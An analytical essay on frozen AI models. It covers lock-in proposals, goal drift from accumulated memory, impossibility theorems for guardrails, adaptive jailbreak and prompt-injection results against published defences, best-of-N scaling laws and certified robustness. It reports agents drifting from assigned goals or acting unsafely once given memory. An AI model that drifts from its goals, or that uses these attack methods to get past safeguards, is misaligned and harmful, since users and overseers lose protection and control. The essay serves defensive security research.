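# Frozen AI models as fixed targets: how attacks accumulate, and what patching risks

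## What a frozen model is and the argument against it

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights nobody changes after deployment. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Keeping them fixed preserves whatever the developers trained into the model, including its skills, refusals and goals. Some writers on the long-term future see this as a way to hold an AI system, or a whole institution that relies on one, to its original purposes for a very long time. But freezing the weights also preserves the model's weaknesses. An attacker who finds an input that makes the model misbehave can use it again next year, and so can anyone the attacker tells. The developers can try to fix the weakness by changing the weights, but then the model is no longer frozen, and its goals may change slightly too.

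### Weights, training and inference

Training sets a model's weights. A training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the output is a prediction of what comes next. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Inference comes after training, when users send inputs and the model computes outputs while the weights stay fixed.

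Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gave a practical reason for separating training from deployment, which is that training updates "are not very reliable and can often ruin the model". A developer can rigorously test a finished model and then run exactly that model, but Goodfellow added that nobody could verify in advance that a training procedure would keep producing good updates indefinitely. So most deployed models are frozen until a new version replaces them. The argument here concerns a model that is frozen permanently.

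### Three borderline cases

The definition covers only the weights. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) writes the state of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) at step t as A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t), where Θ is the model itself, M its memory and context, T its tools and skills, and W the workflow that routes tasks between components. Freezing the model means that Θ_t = Θ_0 at every step, while M, T and W can change freely.

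An assistant with fixed weights counts as a frozen model even if it has a growing memory, writing notes on each job and reading them back before the next. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents of this kind, in which the language model stays fixed and the agent changes only through the past experiences it stores and retrieves. Such an agent's behaviour can still change a good deal. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures and measured how often each then acted unsafely. No model acted unsafely without the memory, but unsafe behaviour appeared once it was added, and the researchers found that particular incidents in an agent's experience could trigger it.

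Memory can also produce goal drift, an unintended change in what a system aims at. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Technical Report*. A language model plays portfolio manager at an invented fund. It is told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds, but receives emails and news items that favour profit. Suppose the model puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it. The drift score is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score measures what the model buys, and the researchers make no claim about its inner states. "Goal" has that behavioural sense from here on.

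Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and the goal of maximising profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift from the goal. Then, without changing any model's weights, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the first 30 quarters, drifting as it went, and gave its record to the other models. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had both been steady on their own, continued in the direction it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

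The claim that a frozen model keeps exactly the same goals is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A language model with weights θ assigns probabilities to outputs y given an input x, written p_θ(y | x). Freezing θ fixes these probabilities for every possible x, but it doesn't fix x itself, which includes the model's stored notes. The same input would produce the same probabilities in fifty years, but the model's behaviour may be very different if its input then includes fifty years of accumulated notes.

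In a different arrangement, engineers put the fixed weights behind a guard, separate software that screens the model's inputs or outputs, and update the guard every week. The model is still frozen, but the system as a whole is not. An input that got through in March may fail in April because the updated guard detects it. The weakness it exploited is still in the weights, and could be exploited again if someone switched the guard off or found a way round it.

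Operators might reset a model to a stored copy every Monday. If the model only accumulates notes between resets, it is frozen, and the reset removes any drift the notes caused. If it also trains on the week's work, it is not frozen during the week, but the reset discards any changes to its weights. This training makes little difference to an attacker, because the reset also discards any repair it happened to make, and an input that worked against the stored copy last Monday works again this Monday. The argument depends on whether the stored copy ever changes, and here it does not.

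### Why anyone would freeze a model

Reliable testing is reason enough for an ordinary company to freeze a model. A much more ambitious reason is to preserve an institution's goals. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible for an institution to pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open whether anyone will use AI this way, and they regard some versions as catastrophic. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

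The first step of their case is that an AI system can be stored. Founders of institutions have so far had to rely on texts, which can't cover every situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a dilemma that a new technology creates. An AI system could spend a long time with the founders, learning how they want their principles applied to all sorts of edge cases. If the whole system were then stored, it could later answer questions that the founders never considered.

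The second step is copying without error. Computers can keep several copies of each piece of data and take the majority version. If each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, and the flips are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about 3 in a million. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as copies are added, and better codes achieve the same protection with less storage. Computation can also be protected, with overhead that grows slowly. A calculation of w operations needs on the order of w log w when the hardware checks itself at each stage. If copies are kept on several continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

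None of this protects against changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may shift its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also propose resets. For a hard or high-stakes decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and tells it only what it needs to know. Better still, it starts several copies, briefs them differently, and has them debate the question. Systems doing routine work are reset to a well-tested state as often as the work permits. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because a system that runs only briefly receives short sequences of inputs, which testers can cover more thoroughly than long ones. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies supervise the one doing it.

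In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a hypothetical example of this. A regime that dominates the world wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, gives that system authority over the police and the military (by then largely AI systems and robots), and stores copies of its weights in several places. The systems that do the enforcing learn on the job, so their weights change. From time to time the regime reloads the frozen original to judge whether they and the rest of the regime still follow the constitution, much as if the US Supreme Court could consult Madison and Hamilton.

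Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the part about preserving information solid. They are less certain about aligning the systems in the first place and about preventing drift, and they concede that they have no arguments that identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also discuss inputs that testers cannot produce. For example, the factors of a very large number are easy to check but extremely hard to find, so a disloyal system could behave perfectly in every test and misbehave only when someone showed it the factors. They propose extra supervision whenever an input is recognisably new, and tools for reading the system's internal computations.

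Error-free copying preserves flaws as well as goals, a drawback that gets little attention in this argument. An error-correcting code restores a weight that makes the model gullible about a certain kind of forged document just as it restores one that helps the model respect the constitution. Redundancy doesn't help either, because the majority vote relies on hardware faults striking copies independently, while an input that deceives one copy of a model will tend to deceive every identical copy that receives it. Briefing the copies differently, as the three authors suggest, gives some protection, provided the attacker hasn't found an input that works across briefings.

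### Attacks and their success rates

An adversarial input is one built to make a model act against its designers' intent. A standard example is a photograph of a dog, altered very slightly so that an image classifier labels it as an aeroplane. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a way of asking that always gets finished answers from a homework tutor that is supposed to give only hints. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a jailbreak in its glossary as an attack that the user makes directly, through the prompt. The user needs no access to the model's weights.

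The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack works. If the pupil tries the trick on 20 exercises and gets 15 finished answers, the rate is 75%. This figure means little without the number of tries the attacker had. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If we assume, generously, that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had only about a 7% chance of working. A model can therefore look fairly robust on single tries and still be easy to break for someone who keeps trying.

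One more term: a patch is a change to a model's weights meant to stop a known attack.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a frozen model goes like this:

1. Any fixed model has inputs that make it act against its goals.
2. Attackers keep finding such inputs, and what they find stays valid and is easy to share.
3. Only changing the model removes them.
4. Changing the model risks changing its goals.

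A designer must therefore trade goal fidelity (how closely the system still pursues its original goals) against adaptability (how well it can respond to attacks its designers didn't foresee).

Much of this is in Goodfellow, who was writing about image classifiers and spam filters. If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker who may submit 10,000 images needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. The attacker then submits the same image 9,950 times, and the classifier is wrong on about 99.5% of all submissions. Improving the classifier lengthens the search but doesn't change the outcome, as long as the error rate is above zero and the deployment lasts long enough. Adding randomness to the outputs doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker can look for an input that fails most of the time. Goodfellow called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and for this reason wanted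 models that keep changing after deployment.

The first premise is about all models, so examples of broken ones cannot prove it. Vassilev (2025) tries to prove something close to it, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that no finite set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt. Even if the premise holds, it does not establish how hard the inputs are to find, which may matter more to a designer than whether they exist.

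The second premise depends largely on how much access attackers have. Goodfellow imagines an intruder trying to fool the face-recognition camera at a guarded gate with specially patterned glasses. If every attempt means walking up to the guard, few intruders will get many attempts. If the same camera system is on sale, the intruder can buy one and experiment at home until the glasses work. A frozen model kept in a vault and used for three cases a year is like the camera that can only be tested at the gate, while one that millions of people can query is roughly like the camera on sale. Sharing can also lead to a flaw being exploited beyond the system where it was found. In an account that NIST published in June 2026, Vassilev observed that once hackers find such a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another with the same weakness.

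I suspect few readers will object to premise 3 at first sight, and it is probably the weakest of the four.

Goodfellow's own toy defence shows why. The classifier keeps a list of every input it has seen and declines to answer repeats, which is enough to defeat an attacker who reuses a single image. The list grows while the weights stay fixed. The defence is crude, since an attacker can vary the image slightly and honest users often send the same email twice. Still, removing a weakness from the weights requires changing them, but stopping an attack from working may not, and the premise treats the two as the same. A good enough guard would let a designer keep the frozen goals and still respond to new attacks.

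The fourth premise is only that a patch risks changing the model's goals, so how much the conclusion matters depends on the size of that risk. Engineers choose a patch because it blocks an attack and passes their tests, but it can also have side effects that the tests don't measure. If they could easily check that a patch hadn't changed the model's goals, there would be little trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving those goals.

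Goal fidelity, as defined above, concerns what the system pursues, and a frozen model under attack may pursue something else for as long as the attacker supplies the input. In MacAskill's regime, a faction that knew how to mislead the stored judge could get it to approve enforcers that no longer hold to the constitution, without changing any weights. Freezing therefore protects goal fidelity against gradual change in the weights, but not against misleading inputs.

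Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would allow some changes to frozen systems. They expect that when a test finds an input that makes the systems behave badly, the institution could usually find the reason and modify the design, which this report calls a patch. Failing that, it could build simple AI systems to recognise such inputs and keep them away, which this report calls a guard. They also think that an institution with enough military and economic dominance need not fear outsiders. Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because some hacks might do more damage in a world with very centralised power than in a decentralised one.

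## Whether every fixed model can be broken

The first premise is that any fixed model has inputs that make it act against its goals. People who say that every AI model can be broken sometimes mean only this, and sometimes mean that an attacker can find such an input with feasible effort, or that the input does serious harm when used. The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it. A patient thief can try all 10,000 combinations of a four-dial lock in an afternoon, but trying every combination of a forty-dial lock would take far longer than a lifetime. Opening either lock does little harm if it secures an empty shed.

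### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's theorem to make the most general argument that breaking inputs exist. The final version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. The paper defines guardrails as anything that enforces an organisation's policy on which prompts to refuse, including cleaned training data, safety training, filters, approval steps and logging. It treats them all as one checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

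The proof assumes that everything an AI system does is computation. Its ideal version also assumes that prompts can be any length. From this, Vassilev derives that infinitely many prompts violate the policy, because putting an irrelevant sentence in front of a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a later form of the result, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 and which concerns the lengths of programs. Take a forbidden prompt x and a number n, and consider this statement:

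"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

For any n, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program of n bits or fewer outputs, because there are only finitely many such programs and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose a search program goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof that no program of n bits or fewer outputs x. The search program has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed part that includes the checker. If n is a million and the fixed part takes 50,000 bits, the whole program is about 50,020 bits long. If it ever printed a prompt, the proof the checker had accepted would be wrong, because a program much shorter than a million bits would have output that prompt. So a sound checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely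 many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that last step is doubtful. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to output x, but a filter can block x without this information. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt is finite and very simple, and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, so a theorem about the limits of guardrails needs a condition about usefulness, which Vassilev's theorem lacks.

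Real systems limit prompt length, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so in principle a table could list the right response to each. Vassilev points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test them all, which is a very good practical reason to expect gaps, but a different reason from Gödel's.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more careful result that accounts for usefulness. A policy is decidable if some procedure can work out, for every possible output, whether the policy permits it. If a model can produce any output, a guard can block everything forbidden and nothing else if and only if the policy is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever erase a file is not, because no procedure can determine what every possible program will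 do. A guard can still block every forbidden output under an undecidable policy, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones. The designer therefore has to choose between letting some attacks through and refusing some harmless requests.

Other impossibility results are similarly limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) derives its impossibility results for prompt filters from cryptographic assumptions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers only software wrappers that preserve usefulness and treat similar prompts similarly. It leaves out safety training, architecture changes, human reviewers and combinations of defences, and it warns against concluding that defence is futile.

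None of these theorems is a reason to prefer patching to freezing, because a patched model is also fixed until the next patch, and its guardrails are still finite. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that letting a system change itself leads to the same obstacle, since someone would have to verify that the changes preserve safety. Vassilev made a similar point to NIST, saying that "you're back to where you started" after adding rules.

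NIST's practical advice is therefore meant to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. The agency recommends that red teams (testers who play the attacker) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating the guardrails against what the testers find, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The operator of a frozen model can follow most of this advice, because testing and recovery plans don't change the weights and many of the guardrails Vassilev lists are separate software.

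### The advantage of moving second

Suppose an office has time to check documents for forged signatures or forged dates, but not both, and a forger can fake either. If the office learns the forger's plan first, it picks the right check and stops every forgery. If the forger learns the office's choice first, he fakes whatever the office won't check, and every forgery gets through. Both sides have the same skills in each case, so the result depends only on who has to choose first.

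A developer who tests a defence against a fixed list of attacks learns the highest success rate of any attack on that list. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works, searching for the highest success rate among all the attacks they can write. Since the attacker can also use the developer's list, their best result is at least as high as the developer's, and often much higher. A frozen model is an extreme case because its developers set its defences once, and attackers can adapt to them for as long as the model is in use.

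*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for unsafe inputs and tests it with an adaptive attack on the models it protected. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 forbidden requests to one model and 94% to another, and the detector flagged none of them. The attacker had optimised only to overcome the model's refusals, not to evade the detector.

### Twelve defences

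*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest demonstration of this advantage. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a filter in front of the model, and some relied on keeping a secret from the attacker. Several were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

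The team searched for attacks in four ways. One used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to success. A third had a language model repeatedly rewrite its most promising attempts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose methods to suit each defence and didn't run all four on every one.

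Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request. The table compares a fixed attack with the breeding method, which could make up to 800 queries per task, against two general-purpose models on simulated office and travel tasks. The medians count only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

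| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard (a guard) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
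| PIGuard (a guard) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor (a guard) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

An automated attacker broke GPT-5 Mini without a defence on three tasks in four, typically after a few dozen queries, even though the fixed attack never succeeded. The attacker failed on the remaining quarter after 800 queries, and on more than half of the tasks when the model was defended with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger query budget would let the attacker succeed on most of the remaining tasks, but they didn't test this.

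The competition gives some reason to believe them. On the 29 scenarios that both the human participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario. Individual attempts often had little chance of success, and against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only two or three submissions in a thousand worked. A crowd can break a model even when nearly everyone in it fails, which is a problem for a model that will face a crowd for decades. Britain's AI Security Institute has also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested.

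Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how few resources that would take. Their query counts suggest that the attacks usually needed few resources, but the counts are less informative about systems that limit how often anyone can send a query.

### How much repeated attempts add

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026), Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for a much weaker attacker. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 forbidden requests. They first tried one prewritten prompt per request, then let another small model make up to ten attempts, revising its prompt after reading each reply. The success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, depending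 on the model and the defence. Their strongest defence added protective instructions to the prompt and had the model review its own answer before releasing it. With this defence, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama.

Another experiment tested whether the attacker was learning from the replies or only benefiting from more tries. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen behind the strongest defence, the prewritten prompts succeeded on 11. An attacker who could read the replies succeeded on 48, and one who learned only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 41. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again, which suggests that limiting attackers' attempts will help the designer of a frozen system more than hiding information from them. An attack on one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

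*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged across defences, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them.

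The same paper has some of the best evidence against the idea that every defence collapses. It describes a model trained on a deliberately varied set of attacks to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. This fixed model held up well, but the attackers had at most a few hundred queries per case, and its builders ran the test themselves. Attacks on MetaSecAlign also had a low success rate until someone other than its builders tested it properly.

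The number of queries needed to find an attack can differ widely between models. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker needed at most 50 queries to find an input that always got past the best single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 900 queries produced no successful attack. A different model wrote the attacks in each case, so the comparison isn't quite fair. And if the 900 attempts had been independent, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 300. At that rate, a casual attacker would usually fail, but one who made 10,000 attempts would get through.

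The harm a jailbreak can do depends partly on how capable the model remains and on what the surrounding system lets it do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average performance loss on test questions was 33.1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the authority to act separate from the text the model reads. Adaptive attackers sometimes got it to answer with a translation or a haiku, but none got it to authorise an action.

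### Guarantees on restricted inputs

The best objection to the first premise is that engineers can sometimes prove that no input within a defined set will break a model, a guarantee called certified robustness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces the standard method, randomized smoothing, to 2019 work on image classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

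If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Say that black is 0, white is 1, σ is 0.5, and a photograph gets 99% of its votes for "dog" and 1% for "aeroplane". Then R is about 1.16. An attacker could change one colour value from black to white, or shift every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.003, and the answer would still be "dog". (In practice the shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability.) But turning a patch of just 3 × 3 pixels from black to white is a change of about 5.2, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The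 method also has costs, because the classifier has to run many times per image and the noise hides details it needs.

Smoothing is harder for text, because Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words. SmoothLLM, the first method with a formal guarantee against jailbreaks, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that this guarantee assumes an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed, which is rarely true. The paper instead assumes that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system takes the majority result of 11 independently altered copies, an attack that works on each copy with probability 20% succeeds only about 1% of the time. An attack that works on each copy with probability 60% succeeds about 75% of the time, so the vote makes it more likely to succeed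 than a single altered copy would. Smoothing therefore suits fragile attacks, such as strings of odd characters, better than persuasive arguments, which remain persuasive with a few typing errors.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs the altered prompt, so that the defence interferes less with harmless requests. It also describes certified defences as protecting against certain types of attack, which leaves models open to other types.

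A narrow input format can make it possible to test every input. For example, a frozen model might control a valve using three sensor readings, each with 1,000 possible values. A computer testing 10,000 combinations a second could get through all one billion in about 28 hours. If the model sets the valve correctly every time, the first premise is false for that system, because no combination of readings can break the model, and an attacker would have to tamper with the sensors instead.

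Engineers can also restrict which inputs may influence the model's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent plans all its steps before reading untrusted material, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They added that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. For example, an agent can plan how to email the minutes to the staff without opening them, but it can't plan how to carry out a letter's requests before reading the letter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten one, so the result is only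 suggestive.

### Whether a judge could use them

These guarantees would only partly protect an AI system that judges open-ended human affairs, like the stored judge in MacAskill's example, because it has to read evidence and arguments written by the parties. Limiting its input to a form with a few checkboxes would make the judge testable, but a person or another system would have to fill in the form for each dispute, and an attacker could mislead that person or system instead.

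A guarantee that small edits won't change a model's ruling is poorly suited to judging evidence. "The minister did sign the order" and "the minister did not sign the order" differ by only four characters, counting the space, but a good judge should treat them very differently. Certifying that the ruling stays the same under any four-character change would therefore sometimes certify a mistake. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a dossier forged from scratch, which changes far more text than any such limit allows.

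Rules enforced outside the model are more promising. They could prevent an AI judge from ordering an arrest on its own authority, or from ruling without a second hearing. That would limit the harm from a misleading input, but it wouldn't make the ruling correct. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, the protection of the system's authority held under adaptive attack, but the protection of its text weakened. A judge's ruling is text, so it would have the weaker protection.

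## How attacks add up against a model that never changes

A model can have many weaknesses and still be safe in practice if nobody ever finds them. But if attackers keep finding and sharing inputs that keep working, the number of attacks the operator of a frozen model has to worry about can only go up. How fast it goes up depends mostly on how hard the remaining weaknesses are to find and how much effort attackers put in.

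### A model of discovery

It is better to count attack families than individual inputs, because an attacker can reword a working input endlessly, and counting every version would exaggerate the problem. An attack family is a group of adversarial inputs that exploit the same weakness, so that one repair could stop them all. For example, every wording of the pupil's trick with the homework tutor belongs to one family. A usable attack is a family that someone has found and that still works.

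Suppose attackers find family i at a rate λ_i, which means that a short spell of effort Δt has a chance of about λ_i Δt of turning it up. The chance that nobody has found it after effort t is then e^(−λ_i t). Adding up the chances of discovery over all families gives the expected number found:

K(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_i t)).

Effort is easiest to measure in years of work by today's attackers, so t is calendar time as long as their number and skill stay the same.

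An invented model has 1,000 families of weaknesses. Attackers find 10 of them at a rate of 1 a year each, another 90 at 0.1 a year, and the remaining 900 at 0.001 a year, so a typical family in the hardest group would take about a thousand years to find. After one year, attackers have found about 16 families, nearly all from the two easier groups. After 10 years they have found 76, and after 100 years they have found 186, almost half of them from the hardest group. Attackers are very unlikely to find any particular family in that group, but the group is so large that they find some.

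If the model is frozen, attackers can keep using every one of these weaknesses. If developers instead repair each weakness 0.1 year (about five weeks) after its discovery, and no new flaws appear, attackers can use only the weaknesses found in the last five weeks.

| Time | Usable attacks if nobody repairs anything | Usable attacks if each repair takes 0.1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 1.3 |
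| 10 years | 76 | 0.4 |
| 100 years | 186 | 0.08 |
| 10 years, with attackers' effort doubling every year | 794 | 21 |

With an average of 0.4 usable attacks, even the patched model has at least one open roughly a third of the time, whereas the frozen model has 76 open all the time.

In the bottom row, attackers' effort grows smoothly and doubles every year. Over ten years, they put in as much effort as they would in 1,476 years at the starting level, and they find most of the families that had seemed out of reach. Repairs that take five weeks no longer keep up, because attackers make 21 new finds in the last five weeks alone.

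The comparison favors patching because it assumes that every repair works, lasts and creates no new weakness. It is also a little unfair to freezing because it ignores what developers can do before they freeze a model. If they searched as much as today's attackers would in a century, repaired everything they found, and only then froze the model, about 814 families would remain, all from the hardest group. Attackers working at today's pace would then find about 8 in the first ten years instead of 76, and their first find would take more than a year on average instead of 18 days. The wait for the first find may matter more than the total, since an attacker often needs only one good attack.

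Nobody knows the rates for a real AI model, and they would be hard to measure. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the cost of finding universal jailbreaks on several leading models. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the average cost per jailbreak doesn't separate distinct jailbreaks from minor variants of the same one, so a hundred finds might belong to a hundred families or only one. The rates also aren't fixed, because attackers can learn from one find where to look for the next.

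### Repeated tries on one model

An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating a request the model has refused, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. If each try has a chance p of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% after 90 tries.

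As an attacker keeps trying, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks much more slowly than the exponential decline we would see if every request had the same chance of being broken on each try. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 tries per request and got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. The success rate roughly followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in tries breaks about the same fraction of the remaining unbroken requests.

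In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (February 2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the difference. They reanalyzed Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 forbidden requests and found that the exponential formula holds for each request separately. But the requests vary widely in difficulty, and once the easy ones succeed within a few tries, a tail of very hard ones remains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests whose chance of success per try is near p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

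A Beta(α, β) distribution has this property. It is a standard way to describe how a probability varies, and the two numbers α and β set its shape. If the chance per try varies across requests in this way, the share still unbroken after N tries is approximately

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Say that α is 0.4 and β is 4, so that the average chance per try is about 9%. If every request had exactly that chance, fewer than 1 in 10,000 would survive 100 tries. With the Beta distribution, about 26% survive 100 tries, 11% survive 1,000 and 4% survive 10,000.

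Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Over 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04, largely because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A short test before freezing could therefore lead developers to worry about the wrong attack.

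The power law has exceptions. Hughes and colleagues broke Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on every request within their budget. With no very hard requests to slow them down, the share of requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that stronger attacks can have a similar effect. On the small Llama-3.2-3B the unbroken share began to fall exponentially, while on the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 the power law persisted under attack. Their explanation is that a strong enough attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of breaking.

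In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. In tests of small Qwen models on 400 requests, the exponent never settled, climbing from about 0.1 after two tries to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. Biroli also attributes the exponential phase to the small size of the test sets. Once every request except the hardest has broken, the curve follows that one request, whose chance of holding out falls exponentially with more tries, like any other request's. This may not apply to the results of Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's theory covers random variations of a request, not the kinds of optimised attack they used. Since Biroli's largest model had only 9 billion parameters, the shape of the curve for leading models remains uncertain. If the exponent keeps climbing, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate an attacker who tries for years.

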